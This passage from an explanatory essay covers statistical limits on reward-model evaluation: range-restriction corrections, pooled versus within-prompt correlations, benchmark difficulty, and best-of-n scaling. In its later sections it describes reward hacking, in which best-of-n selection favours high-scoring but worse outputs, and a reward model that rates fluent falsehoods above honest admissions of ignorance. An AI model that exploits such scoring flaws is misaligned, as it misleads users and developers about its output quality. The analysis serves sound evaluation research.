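Psychologists test the corrections on groups in which everyone has both measurements. They discard the low scorers, correct the correlation among the rest and compare the result with the full group's. A developer with ratings of both typical and selected outputs can make the same comparison for a different purpose. Psychologists regard a bend in the regression line as a nuisance because it makes the correction wrong. The developer wants to detect that bend, since a line that flattens at high scores reflects a real decline in the reward model's accuracy, and can do so by checking where the formula gives the wrong answer.

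Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, give a simple condition for when Case 2 is exact. Divide the slope of the best-fitting line by the scatter around it, once for the selected group and once for the full group, and call the first result divided by the second W. If W is 1, the correction is exact. If W is below 1 it gives too low an estimate, and if W is above 1 too high an estimate. The restriction formula can include W directly:

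r′ / √(1 − r′²) = W × u × ρ / √(1 − ρ²).

This version holds for any relationship between score and rating, so a developer who has both correlations and the spread ratio can solve it for W. If the best-of-16 winners had a pairwise accuracy of 55 per cent instead of the predicted 62, W would be about 0.4, meaning that the slope relative to the scatter would be less than half as large among the winners as among typical answers.

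But W can equal 1 when both assumptions are false. Gross and Fleischman, and later Held and Foley, note that a flatter slope and a smaller scatter can cancel out. Ratings on a five-point scale could easily produce both, since very good answers crowd together at the top. The correlation among selected outputs would then match the prediction, even though each extra point of score brought a smaller gain in rating than it does among typical outputs. A developer should therefore look at the slope as well as the correlation.

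Gross and Fleischman tested the correction on achievement and aptitude scores from 913 schoolchildren. They assembled six sets of three variables, each with a curved regression line, unequal scatter around the line, or both, and selected children partly or wholly on a variable other than the predictor. With 90 per cent of the children kept, the corrected correlation was always within 14 per cent of the true one. With 70 per cent kept, some errors reached 37 per cent. In five of the six sets, the corrected correlation was still closer to the true one than the uncorrected correlation was. In the sixth, the line became steeper and the scatter smaller as scores rose, and the correction usually made the estimate less accurate.

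Held and Foley had far more data, the scores of 147,288 applicants to the US Navy on ten aptitude tests. They used the mechanical comprehension test in place of later performance, so they knew the outcome for everyone. Then they selected between 10 and 90 per cent of the applicants on one composite of the other tests, on a second composite, or on both. Every correction came closer to the true correlation than the uncorrected figure did. But when they selected on both composites, the single-variable correction gave estimates that were much too low over most of that range, and Lawley's formula was more accurate.

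Their results also show that the single-variable correction overestimated the correlation for one composite, which had a long tail of low scores and many people bunched near the maximum. The error grew as selection became stricter. Among the top 10 per cent on that composite, the standard deviation was 1.8, compared with 3.8 among the top 10 per cent on the other. Reward model scores can bunch in the same way, so a developer should calculate u from the actual scores and not from a normal distribution.

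Dunbar's 1982 simulations, reported by Dunbar and Linn, show separately how much error comes from using the wrong formula and how much comes from a relationship that lacks the shape the formulas assume. He selected the top tenth on a third variable, then corrected the correlation with Case 2, which ignores that variable, and with Case 3, which uses it. The next table applies his average errors to a true correlation of 0.60.

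| Relationship to performance | Case 2 estimate | Case 3 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, equal scatter | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Flatter line at extreme scores | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Smaller scatter at extreme scores | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Using the wrong formula here causes about as much error as a flattening line does, so a developer who applies Case 2 to indirectly selected outputs could mistake the first row for a substantial real decline. The Case 3 estimate is close to the true value when the line is straight and much further from it when the line flattens, as a test for real decline requires.

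### The dispute over hiring tests

Psychologists agree on the formulas but have been arguing since 2022 about the spread ratio used in them. Most of what psychologists believe about hiring tests comes from meta-analyses, which pool many studies. Few of those studies report how widely scores varied among the applicants. Meta-analysts have usually taken the average spread ratio from the few that do and used it to correct all the studies.

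Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that this practice had overcorrected decades of research, including some of their own. The spread ratios come from studies that tested applicants, where the employer may have selected on the test itself. But in most meta-analyses, at least three quarters of the studies tested current employees. They had been hired on some other basis, so any selection on the test was indirect.

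Indirect selection narrows the spread of test scores much less than direct selection does. Hiring the top half on the test itself gives a spread ratio of 0.60, and correcting for that raises a small correlation by about two thirds. Sackett and colleagues found no two different selection methods that correlate much above 0.50. At that correlation, the test's spread ratio stays at about 0.90 or higher unless the employer hires one applicant in ten or fewer. Random error in the test scores brings the ratio even closer to 1.

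A European meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests included 120 studies but had spread ratios for only 20, some of them guessed from hiring rates. The average correction factor was 1.61, equivalent to a spread ratio of 0.62. Together with a correction for unreliable performance ratings, this raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78 per cent of the studies had tested current employees.

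Sackett and colleagues made no correction for range restriction where they could find no trustworthy spread ratio. Criteria Corp, which sells hiring tests, lists some of the revised validities beside the 1998 estimates that had been the standard reference.

| Selection method | Estimate from 1998 | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
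| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, moved to the top of the ranking. The estimate for cognitive ability fell, and range restriction accounts for about three quarters of the fall. Correcting for it had raised the old estimate from 0.36 to 0.51. The rest of the fall comes from adding newer studies and jobs of every level of complexity.

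Critics replied that range restriction may have been present even where information about it is missing. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) described conditions in which studies of current employees would have substantial restriction. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) responded that such conditions are uncommon.

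In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) object to treating all tests alike. They write that spread ratios average above 0.90 for personality tests but about 0.70 for cognitive ability tests. They also cite large older reviews in which studies of applicants and of current employees found similar validities, which would be odd if selection had narrowed the scores much more in one group. They propose replacing the missing data with the standard deviation among applicants across the national workforce, reduced by about 10 per cent because the applicants for any one job are more alike. Sackett himself had measured that difference in 1994.

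The choice of ratio makes a considerable difference. Case 2 would raise the revised estimate for cognitive ability from 0.31 to 0.34 with a ratio of 0.90, and to 0.42 with a ratio of 0.70. Sackett and colleagues make the stronger case that a ratio from one kind of study shouldn't be applied to another. But the critics are right that making no correction is also a guess, because it assumes a ratio of exactly 1. That assumption is least convincing for cognitive ability, where an employer may well have hired people on something close to the test.

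The exchange continued in 2025, and neither side has conceded. In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) argued that the new ranking compares validities corrected for range restriction with uncorrected ones, so a test can rank higher only because its validity was corrected. In August, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) replied in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that their principle of conservative estimation was much narrower than the critics claimed, and that most of the objections did not concern it.

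Some new data favour Sackett's position. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) compares a test's validity among employees and applicants, using the same measure of performance, at two large financial institutions with 2,942 and 2,880 people. Selection had not narrowed the applicants' scores, so their validity needed no correction. It did not differ significantly from the employees' uncorrected validity, and correcting the employees' figure would probably have made it too high. Two firms are too few to settle a question about hundreds of studies, but more evidence of this kind could.

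Reward model developers can avoid the dispute by measuring the spread ratio rather than working it out from the share selected, which is one of the mistakes that Sackett and colleagues criticise. At 174 American colleges, an average of 62 per cent of applicants received an offer. If the colleges had selected on the SAT alone, the applicants' scores would have varied 1.54 times as widely as the students'. The actual figure was 1.2, because admissions officers also considered other things. Similarly, if a developer runs best-of-16 and then lets a safety filter or an editor overrule the score, the formula for sixteen draws will usually give too small a spread ratio, and therefore too low a predicted correlation. A reward model that had become less accurate on the highest-scoring outputs could then appear to be performing as expected.

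## Test sets that vary more than the choices they stand for

The examples so far have started from the agreement between score and rating among typical answers to one prompt, but few published figures measure exactly that. Many come from test sets that mix answers to thousands of prompts, or that pair a good answer with an obviously bad one. These answers differ more than those a reward model has to choose between in use, so the measured agreement is too high even before selection.

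### Range enhancement

Psychologists call this range enhancement, which Jane defines as more variation in a sample than in the population it stands for. Some researchers produce it on purpose because it makes a relationship easier to detect. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) describe a study in which researchers gave a large group a questionnaire about anger while driving and kept only the people who scored in the top and bottom quarters. According to Preacher (2015), this method usually raises the correlation but doesn't bias the slope of the regression line.

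The restriction formula also applies when a test set varies more than the choices it stands for, with a spread ratio above 1. Keeping only the top and bottom quarters of a normal distribution raises the standard deviation of scores by 36 per cent, which raises a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71.

A developer who took 0.71 as the correlation among typical answers would then overestimate the reward model's accuracy on selected ones. For best-of-16 winners, the formula would predict a correlation of 0.49 and a pairwise accuracy of 66 per cent. The true values, based on the actual correlation of 0.60 among typical answers, are 0.38 and 62 per cent. The four-point shortfall in accuracy would come entirely from the test set.

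### Pooling answers to different prompts

Some prompts get better answers than others. Almost any language model can name the capital of France, but almost none can do much with a garbled request. A reward model that detects only which prompts are easy will therefore agree with raters across answers to different prompts, even if it can't tell which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

The correlation over the whole pile, or pooled correlation, splits into two parts. Divide each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average, and do the same with the ratings. Let B be the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts, and C the same share for ratings. Then

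pooled correlation = √(BC) × between-prompt correlation + √((1 − B)(1 − C)) × within-prompt correlation.

The between-prompt correlation compares prompt averages, and the within-prompt correlation compares deviations from those averages. Best-of-n depends only on the within-prompt correlation, because all the candidates share a prompt.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured both parts using GPT-5 as a judge, meaning a general language model instructed to score answers rather than a reward model trained to do so. The data had four comparable answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous chatbots. Three answers came from the same Llama model, one of them under different instructions, and the fourth from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg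 compared these scores with quality scores that came with the data, so the study doesn't directly measure agreement with human raters.

The pooled correlation was 0.47, and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores. With these values, the formula gives a between-prompt correlation of about 0.53, which contributes 0.41 of the pooled 0.47.

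Choosing the answer with the highest judge score captured 21.0 per cent of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one. It picked the best of the four answers for 31.6 per cent of prompts, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

The straight-line model predicts roughly this result. Under that model, the gain from best-of-n is the correlation times the gain of a perfect picker, so best-of-n should recover a share of the possible gain about equal to the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts, and their results fit the prediction well.

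| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Anyone who used the pooled figure would have expected too much from all five.

One could also treat the move from the whole pile to a single prompt as ordinary range restriction. Only 26 per cent of the variance in GPT-5's scores lies within prompts, so their standard deviation there is 0.51 times that of the whole pile, and the restriction formula lowers the correlation from 0.47 to 0.26. This nearly matches the measured value, but partly by luck. The formula assumes that the line relating reference scores to judge scores is equally steep within prompts and over the whole pile, and that the scatter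 around it is the same. Within prompts, both are only about half as large, and the two errors cancel. Gross and Fleischman had warned that this could happen.

In ordinary best-of-n, all the candidates come from one model, which may make them harder to tell apart. Landesberg ran a pilot of this kind with GPT-5.2's judgements as the reference. The pooled correlation was 0.70, but the judge recovered only 2.2 per cent of the possible gain. The pilot had 24 prompts, too few for a reliable estimate, but it gives a reason not to assume that a judge with a high pooled correlation will choose well among one model's outputs.

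### Ties

GPT-5 was weak partly because it tended to give round numbers. It used only about twenty different scores and gave equal scores to 66.5 per cent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. For 99 per cent of prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality of the chosen answer is 0.74.

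Ties also make accuracy figures hard to compare. GPT-5 ordered 67.6 per cent of pairs correctly, excluding pairs in which either the judge's scores or the reference scores tied. When unresolved ties counted as half right, the figure was 55.2 per cent.

To test whether the judge could distinguish the tied answers, Landesberg gave it 7,000 pairs side by side and asked which answer was better. Ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent. The share of the possible gain recovered, now measured for a choice between two answers, rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. The set included 500 pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which make both results look better. But 3,662 other pairs had tied on the judge's scores and differed on the reference scores. The judge picked an answer in nearly all of these, and 78.5 per cent of its picks were correct. So it could often detect differences that its scores were too coarse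 to show.

The improvement from pairwise judging may not extend to choices among more candidates. When Landesberg ran every comparison among four candidates and accounted for the cost, pairwise judging did worse than ordinary scoring, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. Incomplete data had suggested a large gain. Pairwise judging is also less necessary for a trained reward model, because the model outputs a continuous number and seldom produces exact ties.

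### Choosing across prompts

The between-prompt part is useful for filtering a training set, which is a reason to keep it. A developer who filters wants more answers from the prompts that models answered well and fewer from those they answered badly.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on six open reward models and 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four answers to each prompt from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They generated twelve more answers to each prompt and subtracted the reward model's average score for those twelve from its scores for the rated answers. This doesn't change the order of the answers to a given prompt, so pairwise accuracy and best-of-n results stay the same.

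The researchers then kept the 30 per cent of all answers with the highest scores. With the original scores, the selected answers had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting the averages lowered this rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points, which for the worst-affected model removed most of the gain from filtering. After the subtraction, 23 to 50 per cent of the selected answers were different, and the replacements had lower ratings than the answers they replaced. Two closed models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected worse answers after the subtraction.

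The value of the between-prompt part depends on the data. In HelpSteer, 26 per cent of the variance in human ratings lies between prompts, far less than the 81 per cent in Landesberg's reference scores. In its successor, HelpSteer2, the share is close to zero, yet 34 to 64 per cent of the variance in the six reward models' scores lies between prompts. A developer therefore needs the within-prompt correlation for best-of-n, and a direct check of the kept answers' quality for filtering. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski didn't establish that better filtering leads to a better trained model; their preliminary comparison detected no difference.

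### Easy pairs

Comparing only answers to the same prompt removes the effect of prompt averages, but a test set can still be too varied. Landesberg's data included a fifth answer to each prompt, written by a model instructed to be unhelpful. Adding it raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of untied pairs that the judge ordered correctly from 67.6 to 88.2 per cent. The judge correctly ordered 98.2 per cent of the pairs that included an unhelpful answer, but it was no better than before at choosing among the other four.

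The running example shows how strongly accuracy depends on the difference in quality. Suppose score and rating are jointly normal with a correlation of ρ, and two answers differ in human rating by g standard deviations. Their scores then differ by ρg on average, with a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ²)), so the chance that the reward model orders them correctly is

Φ(ρg / √(2(1 − ρ²))),

where Φ is again the share of a normal distribution below a given value. The following figures are for a correlation of 0.6, which means an accuracy of 70 per cent on random pairs of typical answers.

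| Difference in human rating (standard deviations) | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 94% |

This reward model would thus be 86 per cent accurate on a benchmark where the two outputs in every pair lie two standard deviations apart. Landesberg found a similar pattern when GPT-5 compared answers side by side. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3 per cent for the smallest differences in reference score to 94.1 per cent for the largest.

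Benchmark designers often deliberately create large differences between answers, because they need pairs in which one answer is clearly right. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, complain that designers often damage a good answer, or alter the prompt, to obtain a bad one. The resulting errors differ from those a reward model meets in use. Their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), instead has 32 answers to each question, all from the same language model, and they use a program or answer key to determine which are correct. They also dropped most questions with fewer than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent correct answers. On pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the best reward model had an average accuracy of 69 per cent over five subjects, and 59 per cent on difficult science questions.

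RewardBench 2 was also designed to be harder than the first RewardBench, and Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower on it. Easy pairs in the first benchmark can explain only part of that drop, because the format also changed, from two answers per question to mostly four. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, a reward model that ranks the right answer above one wrong answer 90 per cent of the time ranks it above three similar wrong answers only 78 per cent of the time. For such a model, the format alone would account for about 12 of the 20 points.

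Several things could explain the rest. Most prompts in RewardBench 2 come from unpublished conversations, so reward models can't have trained on them. Malik and colleagues also suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the first RewardBench, because scores on the two benchmarks agree less closely for other developers' models than for the ones Malik and colleagues trained themselves. Some of the answers are also harder to tell apart.

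Difficulty also varies within RewardBench 2. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, one of the top reward models, scores 95 per cent on detecting off-topic answers but 37 per cent on checking whether answers follow exact instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. Malik and colleagues produced the off-topic answers by rewriting the prompt, while the answers that broke an exact instruction were models' own mistakes. The two tasks require different skills, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of artificial versus natural errors, but the model's average score over both is still a poor guide to its accuracy on either.

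A test set can also be too hard. A reward model will be less accurate on a benchmark that contains only near-identical answers than on typical outputs. Developers can correct either problem by matching the spread of the test answers to the spread of the answers they will choose between.

### What an agreement figure guarantees

Even on well-matched answers, a correlation summarises agreement over all of them, while a choice depends only on which one the scorer ranks first. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) examines how bad the choices could be for a given correlation. Viola measures the loss, which is the quality of the best available answer minus the quality of the chosen one, averaged over prompts, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee of a published correlation is the largest loss that any scorer with at least that correlation could cause.

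Viola gives an example with three candidates on each of three tasks. Two scorers have the same correlation with the real results, 0.954. One picks the best candidate on two of the tasks and loses 0.067 on average, while the other never picks the best candidate and loses 0.200.

More candidates make the guarantee weaker, because a mistake about the top one becomes a smaller part of the total error. With K candidates, a pooled correlation r can guarantee something only if

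1 − r² < 2.92/K.

The correlation must exceed a threshold to rule out the greatest possible loss, which means choosing an answer of quality 0 every time even though one of quality 1 was available. By Viola's exact version of the formula, that threshold is 0.63 for four candidates, about 0.91 for sixteen and 0.954 for 32.

Viola applied this to best-of-32 with the PPE data, which cover five sets of about 500 questions. Fourteen scorers, one of them based only on length, gave 70 correlations. The highest was 0.473, far below the 0.954 needed to guarantee anything. The requirement for pairwise accuracy is even stricter, since it would have to exceed 99.8 per cent to rule out the greatest possible loss. There are 496 pairs among 32 answers, and if only one answer is good, misjudging a single pair can put a bad one on top.

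These limits describe the worst possible scorer, whose errors all fall where they do the most damage. Viola says explicitly that the limits aren't probabilities. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5's pooled correlation of 0.47 doesn't guarantee any gain with four candidates, but its choices recovered 21 per cent of the possible gain. In the running example, a correlation of 0.6 doesn't guarantee any gain for best-of-16 either, but the straight-line model predicts that the reward model will recover 60 per cent of the possible gain.

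In Viola's own calculations with random scorer errors, the largest loss the correlation allowed was 31 times the expected loss for fairly large errors and 180 times for small ones. In the PPE data, pairwise accuracy also ranked the scorers by their actual losses quite well. The median rank correlation with those losses was 0.86 for pairwise accuracy and 0.64 for the pooled correlation.

Some of the actual choices were still poor. In 30 of the 70 cases, the scorer did worse than a rule that always takes the answer in the same position among the 32, such as the seventh, with the position picked afterwards to give the best result. The order of the answers is arbitrary, so this rule can beat a random choice only by luck, which should add about four percentage points with 500 questions and 32 positions. The scorers in those 30 cases therefore beat a random choice by a few points at most.

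A forecast needs an assumption about where a reward model's errors fall. The straight-line model spreads them evenly over all scores, and the worst case puts them on the answers that decide the choice. A single correlation or accuracy figure can't show which is closer to the truth, because it doesn't measure how large the errors are among the highest scores.

### How well benchmark scores have predicted results

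Researchers have also directly compared reward models' benchmark scores with the results of using them. Two early studies, both from 2024, used reward models that have since been replaced by better ones.

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of one small language model. For each prompt, a reward model picked the highest-scoring of sixteen answers, and the language model was trained to prefer that answer to another of the sixteen. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models. Of the dozen measures the researchers tried, pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine reward models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Selecting the best of a dozen measures also makes the correlation look somewhat stronger than it is.

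They also found a negative correlation between the votes and scores on the first RewardBench. They had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so range restriction should have weakened the correlation. But selecting directly on the scores can't reverse the correlation's sign if the relationship is linear. The negative value could be chance, or some developers may have raised their RewardBench scores without making their reward models more useful.

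Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *RETHINKING REWARD MODEL EVALUATION*, trained ten reward models on the same data after reversing a different share of the preferences for each. They used each model in turn in place of human raters and measured how accurately the other nine predicted its preferences. Accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and at 0.64 with the results of training against the score, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different results. Because the ten models differed only in how many wrong labels they had learned from, the study can't show how well accuracy works for comparing reward models with different kinds of faults.

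They found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results most closely when the preferred answer in each test pair came from the middle of the quality range and the rejected one from lower down. It predicted training results most closely when the preferred answer came from the top and the rejected one from the middle. They suggest this is because training pushes answers further up the range, which makes ranking good answers correctly more important. Taking the test answers from the same language model that the reward model would later select from did not consistently improve the predictions.

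The strongest result is the 0.87 correlation Malik and colleagues found between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 performance. Range enhancement affects this figure too, because their 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent. A developer usually chooses among a few good ones. If the benchmark scores of those few vary half as much as the scores of all 113, the restriction formula lowers the correlation from 0.87 to 0.66. The benchmark is therefore better at ruling out weak reward models than at picking the best of the strong ones.

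Benchmark scores have been less dependable for training. Malik and colleagues trained language models against 17 reward models, and some of the highest scorers gave poor results. They attribute this mainly to reward models built from a different starting model than the language model in training, even a closely related one. Results also suffered when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that scores on the first RewardBench are useful overall, but that a higher score doesn't always bring a better trained model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes measures that give more weight to more harmful errors. These usually predict training results better than plain accuracy does, but can still predict them weakly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks of how well reward models follow individual users' preferences,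 and finds rank correlations with results of between 0.03 and 0.37, for both best-of-n and training. *R-Align* (2026) describes the sharpest contrast, between two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks. The language model trained against one kept improving, while the language model trained against the other got much worse even as its reward scores continued to rise.

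## When the reward model is worse among its highest scores

Two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy can give very different results if they differ mainly among the highest-scoring outputs, because those outputs are a small part of any benchmark. Bai and colleagues found an early sign of a problem among these outputs when they saw accuracy fall above a score threshold. Their plot doesn't separate range restriction from the other two causes they named, which are that very good answers may be harder to tell apart and that they are rarer in the training data.

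### Flattening, turning down and wider scatter

For a fixed pool of outputs, all drawn from one language model for one prompt, the restriction formula assumes that human ratings plotted against scores follow a straight line with equal scatter throughout. In a real decline, the highest-scoring outputs depart from this pattern in a way that weakens the link between score and rating. The line may flatten, so that each extra point of score brings a smaller gain in rating. It may turn down, so that the highest-scoring outputs are worse than those just below them. Or it may stay straight while the scatter around it grows.

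Wider scatter, flattening and a downturn at the highest scores matter to a developer to different degrees. Wider scatter lowers the correlation among selected outputs by more than the restriction formula predicts, but it doesn't change the average rating of best-of-n winners, which depends only on the line relating average rating to score. If that line flattens, drawing more outputs helps less, but a larger n can be harmful only if the line turns downward.

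### The weight on the top 1 per cent

To see how much the top of the line matters, give each output a number q, the share of typical outputs that score lower. Let Q(q) be the average rating of the outputs at q. By the reasoning that gave the mean winning score, the winner's q has density nqⁿ⁻¹, since the other n − 1 outputs must all score lower. Averaging the ratings with these weights gives the expected rating of the winner:

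V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(q) n qⁿ⁻¹ dq.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases a study of reward models on this formula, which it credits to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change its result.

In best-of-n sampling, the chance that the selected output comes from the top 1 per cent of scores is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 4 per cent for best-of-4, 15 per cent for best-of-16, 47 per cent for best-of-64 and 92 per cent for best-of-256.

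Suppose the reward model with a correlation of 0.6 has one fault: outputs in the top 1 per cent of its scores are only of average quality. Few random pairs include such an output, so pairwise accuracy on typical outputs falls only from 70.5 to 69.7 per cent. The effect on best-of-n is much larger.

| Draws per winner (n) | Mean rating of winners, straight line | Mean rating of winners, top 1 per cent only average |
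|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 1.70 | 0.10 |

A developer who stopped at 16 draws would lose about a quarter of the expected gain, while one who continued to 256 would lose nearly all of it.

Gui and colleagues also derive the gain from a single extra draw:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ qⁿ(1 − q) dQ(q).

An extra draw changes the result only if it scores higher than all n earlier draws. The factor qⁿ(1 − q) is the chance that the earlier draws all fall below q and the new one falls above it, and it is largest at q = n/(n + 1). The effect of the 17th draw therefore depends mostly on the slope of the line around the 94th percentile of scores, and the effect of the 65th on the slope around the 98th.

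V(n) can therefore fall only if Q(q) falls somewhere, and it never has more turning points than Q(q). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists the four simple patterns that are possible as n grows, apart from a flat line: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and steady decline.

Any test can also miss a sufficiently rare fault. A fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores changes V(n) by at most nδ times the full range of ratings. If the fault affects one output in a thousand, a developer who tests up to n = 32 will see a change of at most 3.2 per cent of the range, which sampling error can easily hide. At n = 1,000, the same fault could affect most of the choices.

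### How errors reach the top

Whether the line turns down depends on how answers get very high scores. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. Suppose also that each score is the quality plus a random error. An answer with a score of s is then either good, with an error of s − 1, or bad, with an error of s. The odds that it is good are the density of errors at s − 1 divided by the density at s.

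With normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1, these odds are e^(s − 1/2), so they grow without limit as the score s rises. The Laplace distribution has longer tails. With a scale of 1, an error that is larger by 1 is always e times rarer, so the odds stay at e however high the score. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has even heavier tails. Among very large errors, one that is larger by 1 is only slightly rarer, so the odds, ((3 + s²) / (3 + (s − 1)²))², approach 1 as the score rises.

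| Score | Chance the answer is good, normal errors | Chance the answer is good, Laplace errors | Chance the answer is good, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 73% | 52% |

When the reward model's errors have heavy tails, a score of 50 is almost no evidence of quality, because an error of 50 is nearly as likely as one of 49. As n grows, the response chosen by best-of-n at first improves, then falls back towards the quality of a random choice. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n in this example is 11.

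The same three outcomes provably hold whenever quality has an upper and lower limit and the reward model's errors don't depend on quality. With normal errors, best-of-n slowly approaches the best possible quality. With Laplace errors, it levels off below that, and with heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to average quality.

In their simulations with heavy tails, raising the overall correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best n only from 12 to 32. With the more accurate reward model, quality still declined past that point, though by less. The shape of the errors determines whether quality declines, and the correlation affects only when the decline starts and how large it is.

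Normally distributed errors can also cause a downturn if they are larger for bad outputs. The scores of bad outputs then spread more widely, so at a high enough score most outputs are bad. Gui and colleagues simulated this too. With an overall correlation of 0.5, quality peaked at n = 4 and had dropped 1.94 standard deviations by n = 512, to well below that of a randomly chosen output. With a correlation of 0.8, the simulated reward model ordered 82.8 per cent of pairs correctly, but quality still fell by 0.60 standard deviations between n = 32 and n = 512.

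In practice, a reward model may well make larger errors on bad outputs, because some are obviously bad while others look excellent but contain a mistake. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model scored a fluent but inaccurate explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an admission of not knowing the answer. People had written both answers for a test, so we can't infer from this example how often a language model would produce one like it.

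### Correct and incorrect answers compete for the top score

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies tasks where a computer can check whether an answer is correct. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores every incorrect one.

Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of incorrect answers one with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of many normal draws lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. If correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect ones the larger spread, the correct answers usually win at first, but the highest incorrect score rises faster. Setting the two highest scores equal,

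μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n),

and solving for n gives the turnover point:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

Yano and colleagues report scores from a reward model called RAMO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Correct answers had a mean score of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49, and incorrect ones had a mean of −4 and a variance of 1.4. The means differ by 1.2, and the standard deviations, 0.70 and 1.18, differ by 0.48. The formula gives exp(1.2² / (2 × 0.48²)), or about 22.

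As Yano and colleagues point out, this is only a rough scale, not the best n. If half the answers are correct and both sets of scores are exactly normal, direct calculation shows that the share of correct choices peaks at 75 per cent, at about n = 7. It falls to 71 per cent at n = 22 and 48 per cent at n = 256, slightly worse than a random choice. The real decline may be milder, because both sets of scores had longer tails on the low side than on the high side.

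The turnover point is also very sensitive to the difference in spread, because the formula squares that difference inside an exponential. When a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the same language model's answers to the harder MATH problems, correct answers had a mean of 8.3 and a variance of 7.1, and incorrect answers had a mean of 4.7 and a variance of 12. Incorrect answers again had the larger spread, but n* is about 25,000, far more answers than any developer would normally draw.

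That sensitivity helps reconcile two of the study's results. Yano and colleagues used a dataset with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. In 70.8 per cent of the cases they examined, correct answers had a higher mean score, but the scores of incorrect answers were more spread out. If scores are normally distributed, this combination eventually makes accuracy fall as n grows. Yet average accuracy over all problems kept rising, from 33.5 per cent at n = 32 to 39.5 per cent at n = 8,192 with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. Three other reward models also improved over that range. On the subset where the researchers identified a downturn, the Skywork model's accuracy fell from 15.7 to 4.9 per cent.

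So a decline on individual problems can be common even when the average improves. But the 70.8 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often this decline matters, because it includes cases whose turnover point can't be reached in practice and assumes that the tails follow a normal distribution, where there are few answers to check that assumption against.

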